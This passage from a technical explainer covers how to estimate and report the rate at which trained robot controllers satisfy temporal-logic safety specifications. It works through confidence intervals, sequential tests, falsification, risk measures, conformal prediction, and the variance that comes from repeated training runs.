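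Some of these questions can't be answered from logs, because episodes may stop early. Hopper's simulator ends an episode when the body's height falls to 0.7 metres, so the log doesn't show whether it would have stayed above 0.6. The arm study has the opposite problem, because its trials on the real robot evidently stopped once the hand was within the original tolerance. The median orientation error at the end of those trials was 7.16 degrees, so more than half would fail a limit of 7 degrees, but a few more steps might have brought the hand closer.

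A longer task horizon can change what the controller learns as well as how hard the test is. In *TGPO*, Meng, Chen and Fan (2025) varied the horizon of STL tasks for a simple moving point from 50 to 1,000 steps. Three existing reinforcement learning methods did well on short tasks, but their success rates dropped sharply on long ones. The drop reflects harder training as well as a harder test. A reward that depends on satisfying the whole formula is rarer in a long task, so the controller has less to learn from.

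### When the formula and the disturbances change together

Suppose a controller satisfies its specification in 95 per cent of episodes. The tester then tightens the formula, adds wind and sensor noise, and gets 60 per cent. Those figures don't show whether the controller copes badly with disturbances or the new formula is harder to satisfy. The table shows three systems that would each produce the same two figures.

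| System | Original formula, no disturbances | Stricter formula, no disturbances | Original formula, disturbances | Stricter formula, disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 65% | 91% | 60% |
| B | 95% | 92% | 64% | 60% |
| C | 95% | 92% | 91% | 60% |

The stricter formula causes most of the drop in system A, and the disturbances cause most of it in system B. In system C, neither change causes many failures alone, but the two together do, perhaps because the disturbances reduce a margin that only the stricter formula requires. An engineer might relax the formula for system A and retrain the controller for system B.

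The two middle columns take little work to produce if the logs are complete, because the tester can evaluate both formulas on both sets of episodes without running new ones. Separating several disturbances takes more work, because each needs its own episodes. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (Beirami and Islam, 2026), for example, combined an inaccurate aerodynamic model, slower actuators, sensor noise and sudden changes of target speed in one stress test of an F-16 throttle controller.

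### Sampling and searching for failures

Testing on random episodes estimates the satisfaction rate but often misses rare failures. If 1 in 1,000 episodes violates the formula, a test of 100 random episodes has a 90 per cent chance of finding no violation. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) describes such testing as highly inefficient at finding rare, catastrophic failures and warns that it can create a false sense of safety.

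Falsification is a search for conditions that make the controller fail. A search program might run an episode, calculate its robustness, and adjust the starting state or the disturbance to lower it in the next episode. The program succeeds when the robustness becomes negative. The search can reveal a failure that random tests would almost never find, and the engineer can replay that episode to see what went wrong.

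Falsification searches for violations, so it does not give a failure rate. If a search finds 40 violations in 100 runs, the violation rate in normal use can't be taken to be 40 per cent, because the runs were chosen to produce violations. The 40 may also be near copies of one another. According to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024), falsification methods tend to converge on a single failure, such as the most likely or most severe one. A search that finds no violations doesn't give a rate either, since it may have missed the conditions that cause them.

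*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) treats finding a failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure as separate tasks. For the third task, when failures are rare, it covers a technique called importance sampling. The tester deliberately draws more episodes from dangerous conditions and then corrects for having done so:

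estimated violation probability = (1/n) Σ fᵢ P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ)

Here fᵢ is 1 if episode i violates the formula and 0 otherwise. P(xᵢ) is the probability of episode i's conditions under the test distribution, and Q(xᵢ) is their probability under the distribution the tester sampled from.

Suppose strong gusts occur in 0.1 per cent of normal episodes, but the tester includes them in half of 100 test episodes. Each gust episode has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. If 40 of the 50 gust episodes violate the formula and none of the others do, the estimate is 40 × 0.002/100 = 0.0008, or 0.08 per cent. A single violation without a gust would have a weight of about 2 and raise the estimate to about 2.1 per cent. The method is therefore reliable only if the tester has a good idea of which conditions lead to failures. It also requires a test distribution with known probabilities, because the weights depend on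 P.

*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) points out that estimating the failure probability can accomplish all three tasks, because the process finds individual failures along the way. For an ordinary satisfaction rate, the simplest approach is to calculate the rate from the random episodes alone and list any failures from the search separately.

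### What a paper needs to publish

A reader should be able to recreate the test from the paper. The table lists the main details, with the arm's kinematic test as an example.

| Condition | What the paper should state | Arm's kinematic test |
|---|---|---|
| Initial states | The range and distribution of every starting value | Each joint uniformly within 15 per cent of its full range on either side of the midpoint, at rest |
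| Goals and surroundings | How the program places targets and obstacles, and which placements it rejects | Uniformly random joint angles; the program redraws targets within 15 cm of the shoulder |
| Disturbances and noise | The type, size and timing of each, or a statement that there were none | No disturbances described; the joints follow every command exactly |
| Horizon | The number and length of steps, and what ends an episode early | 300 steps of 0.01 seconds; success ends the episode |
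| Formula | Every threshold and window, and the steps from which the tester evaluates it | Within 4 cm and 8.6 degrees at the same step, at any time in the episode |

The description should also include the number of attempts per starting state. Meng and colleagues gave each competing method ten attempts from every start and kept the one with the highest robustness, while their own method had only one. If a controller satisfies a formula in 20 per cent of single attempts and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 per cent. The extra attempts favoured the competitors here, but a reader who mistook a best-of-ten rate for a single-attempt rate would greatly overestimate how often the controller satisfies the formula.

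Papers that average over several formulas should also publish the rate for each one. Meng and colleagues report an average success rate of 62 per cent for their method over ten tasks on a four-legged robot. With that average, the robot could have succeeded about 62 per cent of the time on every task, or nearly always on six and almost never on the other four.

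## How certain a satisfaction rate is after n episodes

For a single trained controller, the tester can calculate how far the satisfaction rate k/n is likely to be from the satisfaction probability p. This likely distance depends mainly on the number of episodes n.

### The binomial model

Suppose the tester draws the conditions of every episode independently from the same test distribution. Each episode then satisfies the formula with probability p, whatever happened in the others. A particular sequence of k satisfied and n − k violated episodes has probability pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. There are C(n, k) = n!/(k!(n − k)!) such sequences, so the probability of exactly k satisfied episodes is

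P(k) = C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

This is the binomial distribution. It still applies if some starts are much harder than others, because p averages over easy and hard starts.

The standard deviation of the measured satisfaction rate k/n is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true rate, so halving the standard deviation takes four times as many episodes. With p = 0.9, the probability of a perfect score in 20 episodes is 0.9²⁰, or 12 per cent.

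### Why the textbook interval fails at 100 per cent

A 95 per cent confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true p in 95 per cent of repeated tests. The textbook version, with p̂ = k/n, is

p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

The Wald interval, p̂ ± 1.96√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), treats the observed satisfaction rate p̂ = k/n as normally distributed, and a normal variable falls within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean 95 per cent of the time. The true standard deviation depends on the unknown satisfaction probability p, so the formula uses p̂ in its place. If every episode satisfies the specification, 1 − p̂ is zero and the interval is 100 per cent ± 0, even after three episodes.

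The formula also works badly just below 100 per cent. The apple-picking arm that Deniz and colleagues tested reached 19 of 20 targets in the restricted area. For that result, the formula gives an interval of 85 to 105 per cent, but a success rate cannot exceed 100 per cent.

### The Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals

The Wilson interval avoids the problem by giving each candidate value of p its own standard deviation. It contains every p for which

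|p̂ − p| ≤ z √(p(1 − p)/n), with z = 1.96

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic inequality in p:

(1 + z²/n) p² − (2p̂ + z²/n) p + p̂² ≤ 0

Its two roots are the limits of the interval:

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

*Noise-Invariant Spatial Encoding for 3D Manipulation Policies under Depth Corruption* (2026) reports such intervals for real robot arms. In one task, a learned policy removed the lid of a Petri dish in 20 of 30 attempts. With p̂ = 0.667, the first two terms sum to 0.731, the square-root term is 0.180 and the denominator is 1.128. The limits are therefore (0.731 − 0.180)/1.128 = 0.488 and (0.731 + 0.180)/1.128 = 0.808. These 30 attempts fit a true success rate of 50% almost as well as one of 80%.

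The Clopper-Pearson interval uses the binomial probabilities directly. Its lower limit p_L is the value of p at which a count of k or more would have a probability of only 2.5 per cent, and its upper limit p_U is the value at which a count of k or fewer would:

Σ C(n, i) p_Lⁱ (1 − p_L)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.025, summing over i from k to n

Σ C(n, i) p_Uⁱ (1 − p_U)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.025, summing over i from 0 to k

The lower limit is 0 if k = 0, and the upper limit is 1 if k = n. Otherwise, statistical software solves the equations. For the arm, which satisfied the specification in 19 of 20 episodes, the Wilson interval is 76 to 99 per cent and the Clopper-Pearson interval is 75 to 99.9 per cent.

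Clopper-Pearson intervals contain the true satisfaction rate p at least 95 per cent of the time for every p and n. Wilson intervals are usually narrower, but their coverage is only approximately 95 per cent. For example, if p is 99.85 per cent and n is 100, the Wilson interval contains p only when all 100 episodes satisfy the formula, which happens in 86 per cent of tests. With 99 satisfied episodes, the upper limit is 99.82 per cent, just below p. This error makes the controller look slightly worse than it is, but in very small tests the Wilson lower limit can be too high. Clopper-Pearson is therefore safer for a guarantee.

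An interval can describe the rate of any yes-or-no outcome. *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026) calculates separate Wilson intervals for how often an underwater robot succeeds, flips over or fails to keep the required distance from a pipe, using 30 episodes for each controller. If the robot never flips over in a controller's 30 episodes, its true flip rate with that controller could still be as high as 11 per cent. Each interval has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, so when a study reports three, the chance that all three are correct could be as low as 85 per cent.

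The width of the interval also depends on the satisfaction rate. *DynamicManip* (2026), a study of robots that handle moving objects, reports Wilson intervals for 100 trials per setting. An interval near the middle of the range, from 44 to 63 per cent, is about twice as wide as one near the top, from 88 to 97 per cent.

### Perfect scores and the rule of three

When all n episodes satisfy the specification, the Wilson lower limit simplifies to n/(n + z²) and the Clopper-Pearson lower limit to 0.025^(1/n). If only the lower limit matters, the tester can put the whole 5 per cent error on that side, which changes the Clopper-Pearson limit to 0.05^(1/n).

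| Perfect score | Textbook lower limit | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson | One-sided exact limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10/10 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| 20/20 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| 30/30 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| 50/50 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| 100/100 | 1 | 0.963 | 0.964 | 0.970 |
| 1,000/1,000 | 1 | 0.9962 | 0.9963 | 0.9970 |

A controller that breaks its safety limits in more than 3 per cent of episodes could still score 100/100, the best SAT score in Singh and Saha's comparison. For a score of 99/100, the Wilson interval runs from 94.6 to 99.8 per cent.

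After n episodes without a violation, the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that the violation probability is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this approximate one-sided limit the rule of three. To derive it, let v be the violation probability, so that the probability of n episodes without a violation is (1 − v)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − v) = ln 0.05 = −2.996. For small v, ln(1 − v) is close to −v, so v is close to 3/n.

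By the same equation, claiming a satisfaction probability of at least 95 per cent takes 59 violation-free episodes, 99 per cent takes 299, and 99.9 per cent takes 2,995, because 0.999²⁹⁹⁵ is just below 0.05. For Hopper, 2,995 full episodes take less than seven hours of simulated time. They would take far longer on a real robot that someone has to reset by hand after every episode.

Those episode counts apply only if there are no violations. If one violation is allowed, supporting the 99.9 per cent claim takes about 4,740 episodes. A tester who plans 2,995 episodes, sees a violation and carries on to 4,740 has had two chances to pass, so the total chance of wrongly accepting the claim exceeds 5 per cent. The tester therefore has to fix both the number of episodes and the permitted violations in advance, or use a test designed for continuous checking.

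### Ten episodes or a hundred

In *RoboLab*, Yang, Dagli and colleagues (2026) tested general-purpose robot policies on 120 simulated tabletop tasks, with 10 episodes per task. They estimate that the 95 per cent interval for a single task is about ±30 percentage points when the success rate is near 50 per cent, and ±19 points when it is near 90. With 100 episodes, the intervals shrink to about ±10 and ±6 points. They recommend at least 100 episodes per task for conclusions about individual tasks or about differences of less than 10 points between policies.

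Their figures match the textbook formula, so they are too optimistic when the satisfaction rate is high and there are few episodes. For 9 successes in 10, ±19 points would give a range of 71 to 109 per cent, whereas the Wilson interval runs from 60 to 98 per cent, with a lower limit 30 points below the observed rate.

Yang and colleagues report averages over tasks for this reason. Their best policy, π0.5, succeeded in 28 per cent of about 1,200 episodes. If those episodes were independent draws from one distribution, the interval would be about ±2.5 percentage points. That interval applies to the average over the benchmark, and the success rate on any one task remains very uncertain.

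### Choosing the number of episodes in advance

Computer scientists use the same statistics to check systems too large to analyse exhaustively, a method called statistical model checking. It simulates many independent runs, counts those that satisfy a temporal-logic formula, and attaches a confidence level to the result (Ngo and Legay, 2015, *Dependability Analysis of Control Systems using SystemC and Statistical Model Checking*). It can estimate p or test whether p is at least some threshold θ.

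For estimation, the user chooses a maximum error ε and a risk δ of exceeding it. Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any p, then gives the number of episodes:

P(|k/n − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

Setting the right side to δ and solving for n gives

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, n is 3.689/0.0002, or about 18,400 episodes. An error of 0.05 takes 738 episodes, and an error of 0.1 takes 185. The tester can calculate these numbers before running any episodes, because they don't depend on the controller.

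Hoeffding's inequality is simple, but it requires more episodes than necessary. *What Are the Odds?* (2024) examines the widths of Clopper-Pearson and corrected Wilson intervals, which are greatest when about half the runs succeed. A tester can plan for this worst case by running about 9,700 episodes, which is enough to keep both Clopper-Pearson limits within 0.01 of the observed rate and is roughly half the number Hoeffding's inequality requires.

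An error of 0.01 is also a poor target for a very safe controller. If the observed satisfaction rate is 99.9 per cent, a margin of 1 percentage point allows a violation rate of 1.1 per cent, 11 times the observed 0.1 per cent. For such a controller, the tester should set a limit on the violation probability and use the exact calculation for perfect or nearly perfect scores.

### Wald's sequential test

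Deciding whether the satisfaction probability p exceeds a threshold often takes fewer episodes than estimating p. The tester chooses two values p₀ < p₁ and tests H₀: p ≤ p₀ against H₁: p ≥ p₁. The values between p₀ and p₁ form the indifference region, where either answer is acceptable. Without this region, the test might never end for a controller whose p is exactly at the threshold.

The tester also sets two error probabilities. α is the probability of accepting H₁ when p is p₀, and β is the probability of accepting H₀ when p is p₁. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test then proceeds as follows, in the form that *Differentially Private Algorithms for Statistical Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) uses:

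1. Start a running total at zero.
2. Run an episode. If it satisfies the formula, add ln(p₁/p₀), which is positive. If it violates the formula, add ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)), which is negative.
3. If the total reaches ln((1 − β)/α), stop and accept H₁. If it falls to ln(β/(1 − α)), stop and accept H₀. Otherwise, run another episode.

The total is the logarithm of the ratio of the observed verdicts' probability under p₁ to their probability under p₀. With p₀ = 0.90, p₁ = 0.95 and both error probabilities at 0.05, an episode that satisfies the formula adds 0.054, a violation subtracts 0.693, and the limits are 2.944 and −2.944. The table shows a test in which only episode 21 violates the formula.

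| After episode | Satisfied so far | Running total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.054 | continue |
| 20 | 20 | 1.081 | continue |
| 21 | 20 | 0.388 | continue |
| 68 | 67 | 2.929 | continue |
| 69 | 68 | 2.983 | accept H₁ |

Without the violation, the test would have ended after 55 episodes. A controller that violated the formula every time would fail after 5.

For the same two hypotheses and error probabilities, a test with a fixed number of episodes and a pass mark takes about 300 episodes. *Statistical Model Checking* (2010) calls this a single sampling plan. Wald's test takes about 160 episodes on average if p is 0.95 and about 130 if p is 0.90. According to *SReach* (2014), a paper on a verification tool for systems with random behaviour, Wald's test has the smallest average sample size of all sequential tests. However, the number of episodes in any one test is unpredictable,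 which makes it hard to schedule time on a robot.

In this example, the test limits the risk of accepting H₁ when p = 0.90 to about 5 per cent. Accepting H₁ is therefore evidence that p is above 0.90, but it doesn't establish that p is at least 0.95. The difference matters more at higher thresholds. With p₀ = 0.99 and p₁ = 0.999, a controller passes after 326 episodes without a violation. That supports the claim that p exceeds 0.99, but claiming that p is at least 0.999 would take 2,995 such episodes.

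The satisfaction rate at the end of a sequential test is also a biased estimate of p, because the test stops when the results have been unusually good or bad. The test in the table stops at 68 satisfied episodes out of 69, or 98.6 per cent. If the tester wants an estimate as well as a decision, the simplest approach is to run a separate set of episodes with a fixed n.

### What the lowest robustness adds

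All of these calculations reduce each episode to a yes or no. Robustness values can support a stronger statement from the same episodes because they also measure how narrowly each one satisfied the formula.

Suppose a tester runs N independent episodes and the lowest robustness observed is ρ*. For a chosen fraction e, some robustness value q separates the worst e of all possible episodes from the rest. ρ* exceeds q only if all N episodes fall outside that worst fraction, which has probability at most (1 − e)ᴺ. Therefore, with confidence at least 1 − (1 − e)ᴺ, at least a fraction 1 − e of all possible episodes have robustness ρ* or higher.

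With e = 0.05, 59 episodes give 95 per cent confidence. If the lowest robustness in 59 Hopper episodes were 0.12, the tester could claim with that confidence that at least 95 per cent of episodes have a robustness of 0.12 or more. Counting verdicts would support the same percentage, but only for a robustness above zero. The claim based on the lowest robustness also covers stricter versions of the formula, such as one with every threshold tightened by 0.1.

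Krasowski, Akella and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees Satisfying Temporal Logic Specifications*, applied this bound to a mobile robot that must drive to a goal and evade a moving obstacle in a prescribed way. They first tested a hand-designed safe controller with small random changes to its inputs. They then trained an agent to choose changes within the same range and tested the result on 50 episodes. The lowest value was 0.221, so they could state with 92.3 per cent confidence (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) that at least 95 per cent of episodes would reach that value.

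Krasowski and colleagues define "robustness" as −1 if the robot violates the formula, and otherwise as a score for approaching the goal and finishing quickly. Their bound of 0.221 supports a claim about safety because it is positive, but it doesn't measure how close the robot came to a violation. In one example on real robots, the learned agent scored 0.114. This doesn't contradict the bound, which they calculated from simulations and which allows 5 per cent of episodes to score lower.

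A minimum depends on a single episode, so it is a poor way to rank controllers. The safe controller had a higher minimum (0.276) than the learned agent, but the learned agent had a slightly higher mean over 200 episodes (0.78 compared with 0.76). Using the second-lowest value makes the bound less sensitive to one bad episode, but the tester then needs 93 episodes instead of 59 for a bound that holds for at least 95 per cent of episodes with 95 per cent confidence.

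### Risk measures

Two controllers can violate a formula equally often but with very different severity. Suppose controllers C and D both have a robustness of 0.4 in 85 per cent of episodes and 0.1 in another 10 per cent. In the remaining 5 per cent, C has a robustness of −0.02 and D has −0.5. Both have a satisfaction probability of 95 per cent, but D's violations are much worse.

*Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) measures such differences by treating negative robustness, Z = −ρ, as a loss. The value-at-risk at level β is the smallest value that the loss stays at or below in at least a share β of episodes. The conditional value-at-risk is roughly the average loss in the worst 1 − β of episodes. At β = 0.9, both controllers have a value-at-risk of −0.1. In each controller's worst tenth of episodes, half are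 violations and half have a robustness of 0.1, so the conditional value-at-risk is −0.04 for C and 0.20 for D.

A sample average of the worst episodes is uncertain, so Cleaveland and colleagues give upper limits that hold with probability at least 1 − δ. For the value-at-risk, they take the observed value at a higher level, β + c, where

c = √(ln(π²N²/(3δ)) / (2N))

With β = 0.9 and δ = 0.05, c is 0.26 for 100 episodes. The required level would be 1.16, but levels can't exceed 1, so the method gives no bound. With 1,000 episodes, c is 0.095, and the bound comes from the sixth-lowest robustness. The lowest-robustness bound needs far fewer episodes, since the lowest value in 29 is enough to bound the value-at-risk at β = 0.9 with 95 per cent confidence.

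The conditional value-at-risk needs an extra assumption, a known largest possible loss b, because a rare but enormous failure could otherwise change the average without appearing in the sample. If O₁ to O_N are the observed losses in ascending order and O_(N+1) = b, the limit is

b − (1/(1 − β)) Σ (Oᵢ₊₁ − Oᵢ) max(0, i/N − √(ln(1/δ)/(2N)) − β), summing over i from 1 to N

Cleaveland and colleagues print the formula with β and 1 − β swapped, which does not match their definition. For example, when losses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the worst tenth averages 0.95, but with β = 0.9 the printed formula approaches 0.55 as N grows.

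For 100 episodes and δ = 0.05, the square root in the formula is 0.12. This is larger than 0.1, the fraction of episodes that β = 0.9 selects, so the limit is b whatever the data. With 1,000 episodes the square root is 0.039, which in effect assigns the largest possible loss, b, to 39 per cent of the worst tenth. A tester who sets b very high to be safe will therefore get a very high limit.

### Conformal prediction

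Conformal prediction uses past robustness values to give a probabilistic lower bound on the robustness of the next episode. If N past episodes and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable, the next value is equally likely to take any of the N + 1 ranks. The probability that it falls below the r-th lowest past value is then at most r/(N + 1). After 19 episodes, for example, the probability that the next robustness value is no lower than the lowest so far is at least 95 per cent.

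The lowest-robustness bound needs 59 episodes for a result that looks the same as the one conformal prediction gives with 19. The 95 per cent in conformal prediction is an average over all the sets of 19 episodes that the tester might have drawn. For one particular set, the share of future episodes above its lowest robustness value may be less than 95 per cent, and the probability of this can be as high as 0.95¹⁹, or 38 per cent. Someone who will use the same set of episodes to certify thousands of later runs needs the stronger guarantee of the lowest-robustness bound.

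Conformal prediction can also give each start its own lower limit on robustness. The tester first trains a model on one set of episodes to predict robustness from the starting conditions, then runs another 99 episodes and subtracts the actual robustness from each prediction. If the fifth-largest difference is 0.08, the next episode's robustness is at least its prediction minus 0.08, with a probability of at least 95 per cent. A start with a predicted robustness of 0.30 gets a lower limit of 0.22, and one with 0.05 gets −0.03, which means the episode may violate the specification.

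Fan and colleagues divided ranges of starting conditions into safe, unsafe and unknown regions, using conformal inference with a prediction model. The guarantee is again an average, this time over starting conditions as well. If 5 per cent of starting conditions are unusually difficult, the limits could be wrong for all of them and correct for the rest.

### Dependent episodes and changed conditions

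Dependence between episodes makes the effective sample smaller than n. In the extreme case, a tester runs a deterministic controller ten times from each of 10 starts in a deterministic simulator, so 90 of the 100 verdicts are copies. A perfect score then supports a lower limit of 0.72, the same as for 10/10, instead of 0.96.

Partial dependence is more common, for example when several episodes share an object layout or take place on the same windy day. If the episodes come in groups of m and the verdicts within a group have correlation r, the effective number is approximately

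n / (1 + (m − 1) r)

In *RoboLab*, the 10 episodes of each task should be treated as a correlated group if the aim is to predict success on new tasks of a similar kind. If the correlation within a task is r = 0.3, the 1,200 episodes give about as much information as 324 independent ones, and the interval around the 28 per cent success rate widens from ±2.5 to about ±5 points. If every task either always succeeded or always failed, the effective number of episodes would be 120 and the interval about ±8 points.

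The unit of repetition matters for the same reason. Je-Gal, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as MDP Designers*, repeated the whole process of designing and training a robot policy 10 times per task and calculated Wilson intervals for the success rates. The n in those intervals is 10, regardless of how many episodes each policy completed.

Selecting a controller on its test results also makes an interval calculated from those results unreliable. Suppose ten controllers each have a satisfaction probability of 95 per cent. Each has an 8 per cent chance of a perfect score in 50 episodes, but the chance that at least one of them does this is 55 per cent. The tester therefore has to test the chosen controller again on new episodes before calculating an interval.

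Even a valid interval applies only to the distribution that produced the episodes. Suppose a controller satisfies its specification in all of 100 episodes without wind, so the lower limit is 0.963. If 10 per cent of real episodes have wind, and the controller might fail in all of them, the lower limit for real use is 0.9 × 0.963 = 0.87. Running 10,000 more episodes without wind could raise this limit only to about 0.90.

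A study can change the distribution of episodes when it increases n. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) first tested robot policies in simulation from the same starting conditions as on the real robot, which kept the number of trials low and the Clopper-Pearson intervals wide. A larger set of simulated episodes made the intervals much narrower. But for two of the three tasks, routing a rope and pushing a block, the larger set also used a wider range of starting conditions, so the narrower intervals are for slightly different success probabilities.

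Robustness gives some protection against changed conditions if the size of the change has a known limit. Cleaveland and colleagues prove that if every trajectory of the changed system stays within a distance Δ of the corresponding original trajectory, the value-at-risk and conditional value-at-risk of the loss rise by at most Δ. For example, if Δ is 0.05 and at least 95 per cent of episodes had a robustness of 0.12 or more in the original system, at least 95 per cent will have 0.07 or more in the changed system. A controller whose risk is at least 2Δ lower than another's will still be no riskier after the change.

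Finding Δ is the hard part. One method multiplies limits on how much the robot, its sensors and its controller can amplify a small difference, which gives a bound that generally grows at every step. If differences can grow by 5 per cent per step, a 1-millimetre difference could reach 13 centimetres after 100 steps, more than the 0.12 margin in the example.

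## Why many episodes do not replace many training runs

The claim that a controller satisfies the formula in 95 per cent of episodes is about one trained network, so the intervals for a single controller apply to it. To claim that a method produces controllers that satisfy the formula, we need evidence from several training runs, because the claim covers networks that nobody has trained yet. Singh and Saha used 100 evaluation seeds per controller but describe no repeated training, so their results give little evidence of how each reward rule would perform with new training seeds.

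Extra test episodes are appealing because testing takes much less time than training. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) took almost 13 hours to train one controller for a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four rotors. The trained controller takes 0.62 milliseconds per decision, so the 106,000 decisions in 1,000 test episodes take about 66 seconds.

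### The variance of a mean over training runs

Suppose a method's training runs produce controllers whose satisfaction probabilities have mean μ and standard deviation τ. A tester trains m controllers, runs n episodes with each and averages the m satisfaction rates. The variance of that average is

τ²/m + σ²/(mn), where σ² = μ(1 − μ) − τ²

The τ² term comes from differences between controllers, and only more training runs can reduce it. The σ² term comes from random variation between episodes of the same controller. If a controller has satisfaction probability p, the verdict on one episode has variance p(1 − p), and σ² is the average of this variance over training runs. The average of p is μ and the average of p² is μ² + τ², which gives the expression above.

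Suppose the mean satisfaction rate is μ = 0.9, its standard deviation across training runs is τ = 0.08, and each of m = 5 runs is tested on n = 100 episodes. The between-run part of the variance is 0.0064/5 = 0.00128, and the within-run part is 0.0836/500 = 0.00017. The standard error is the square root of their sum, 0.038. Pooling all 500 episodes as if they were independent gives √(0.9 × 0.1/500) = 0.013, about a third of the correct value. For a claim about the method, these 500 episodes give about as much precision as 62 independent ones.

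| Training runs | Episodes per run | Total episodes | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 0.081 |
| 5 | 100 | 500 | 0.038 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 50,000 | 0.036 |
| 10 | 50 | 500 | 0.028 |
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 0.019 |
| 50 | 10 | 500 | 0.017 |

With five training runs, using a hundred times as many episodes barely changes the standard error. Doubling the number of training runs lowers it by a quarter, even if the total number of episodes stays the same.

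In practice the tester doesn't know τ, but can estimate the standard error as s/√m, where s is the standard deviation of the m observed rates. These rates already include the random variation between episodes, so s/√m covers both parts of the formula. Because s comes from only a few values, the multiplier for a 95 per cent interval is larger than the usual 1.96. For five runs, Student's t distribution gives 2.78, so a standard error of 0.038 means an interval of about ±11 percentage points, compared with ±2.6 if the episodes were pooled.

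DeepLTL reports a success rate of 0.71 on unseen temporal-logic formulas, with a standard deviation of 0.10 across five seeds. With 100 trajectories per seed, chance variation between episodes would alone produce a standard deviation of about 0.045. If the seeds were separate training runs, the remaining spread between controllers was about 0.09, and the standard error of the mean was 0.045, compared with the 0.020 calculated by pooling all 500 trajectories.

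The formula also shows how to divide a fixed budget. If one training run costs as much as c test episodes, the standard error is lowest when each run gets

n = √(cσ²/τ²)

test episodes. A Hopper training run takes about as many simulation steps as 1,000 full episodes. With c = 1,000 and the values above, n is about 114. Anyone with time for more should train another controller. Training also involves updating the networks, so c is larger in practice, but n grows only with its square root.

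### Runs that always succeed or always fail

Yun and colleagues trained controllers with a built-in safety layer, which adjusts any input that would leave the system unable to return to a safe region. They compared their method, PS2-RL, with existing ones on two tasks. A unicycle-like vehicle had to stay in its lane, and a quadrotor had to fly a loop below a 3-metre ceiling. In both tasks, the controller was rewarded for following a path that left the permitted region. An episode counted as safe only if every state met every constraint, as in an "always" clause.

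Each method had ten training runs, one per seed. During each run, the network was tested periodically on ten episodes, and one checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, was chosen for a final test of 1,000 episodes. This gives 10,000 final test episodes per method. The table shows some of the results. SAC-Lagrangian and CPO train against a violation cost, while model predictive shielding (MPS) switches to a backup controller when the learned controller's next step might make recovery impossible.

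| Task and method | Safe episodes, all runs pooled | Interquartile mean of the runs (95% interval) | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor, CPO | 70.0% | 83.3% (33.3 to 100%) | 0% |
| Quadrotor, SAC-Lagrangian | 58.6% | 64.3% (19.0 to 100%) | 0% |
| Unicycle, SAC-Lagrangian | 30.0% | 16.7% (0 to 66.7%) | 0% |
| Unicycle, MPS | 97.8% | 97.8% (97.5 to 98.2%) | 96.8% |
| Both tasks, PS2-RL | 100% | 100% (100 to 100%) | 100% |

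To calculate an interquartile mean, the tester sorts the runs, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. Common software rounds the size of each quarter down, so with ten runs it drops two from each end. Agarwal and colleagues recommended this measure in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), a paper about how unreliable comparisons are when they are based on a few training runs.

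The CPO figures for the quadrotor fit seven controllers that were safe in every episode and three that were never safe. The overall average would then be 70 per cent. Dropping the two highest and two lowest results would leave five at 100 per cent and one at 0, which average 83.3 per cent. For SAC-Lagrangian on the unicycle, three controllers that were always safe and seven that never were would reproduce both 30.0 and 16.7 per cent. The ends of both intervals are also multiples of one sixth, as they would be if each controller were either always or never safe. This is an inference from the published summaries, but the match is hard to explain otherwise.

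If it is right, the 10,000 CPO episodes contain only ten independent results. Treating the episodes as independent would give 70 per cent ± 0.9 points, whereas the Wilson interval for 7 successful runs out of 10 goes from 40 to 89 per cent. In the variance formula, τ² is then at its maximum, μ(1 − μ), so σ² is zero and extra episodes from the same runs do not reduce the variance.

For MPS, by contrast, pooling the episodes gives an interval of 97.5 to 98.1 per cent, almost the same as the one Yun and colleagues calculated from the ten runs. Pooling would have done no harm there, but a tester can find that out only by training several controllers.

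The interquartile mean is useful when a few extreme runs distort an average. CPO's mean sideways tracking error on the unicycle was 4.83 metres, with a standard deviation of 6.25 across runs, while the interquartile mean was 2.51. But the interquartile mean discards the worst quarter of runs, which is a serious drawback when measuring safety. A method that failed in every episode of two runs out of ten and succeeded in every episode of the rest would have an interquartile mean success rate of 100 per cent. The ordinary mean across runs is easier to interpret because it estimates the probability that a newly trained controller satisfies the formula in a new episode.

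Reporting the worst run reveals such failures, but the result depends on the number of runs. If 10 per cent of training runs fail, the chance of seeing at least one failure is 27 per cent with three runs, 65 per cent with ten and 88 per cent with 20. A study with more runs therefore tends to report a worse minimum for the same method.

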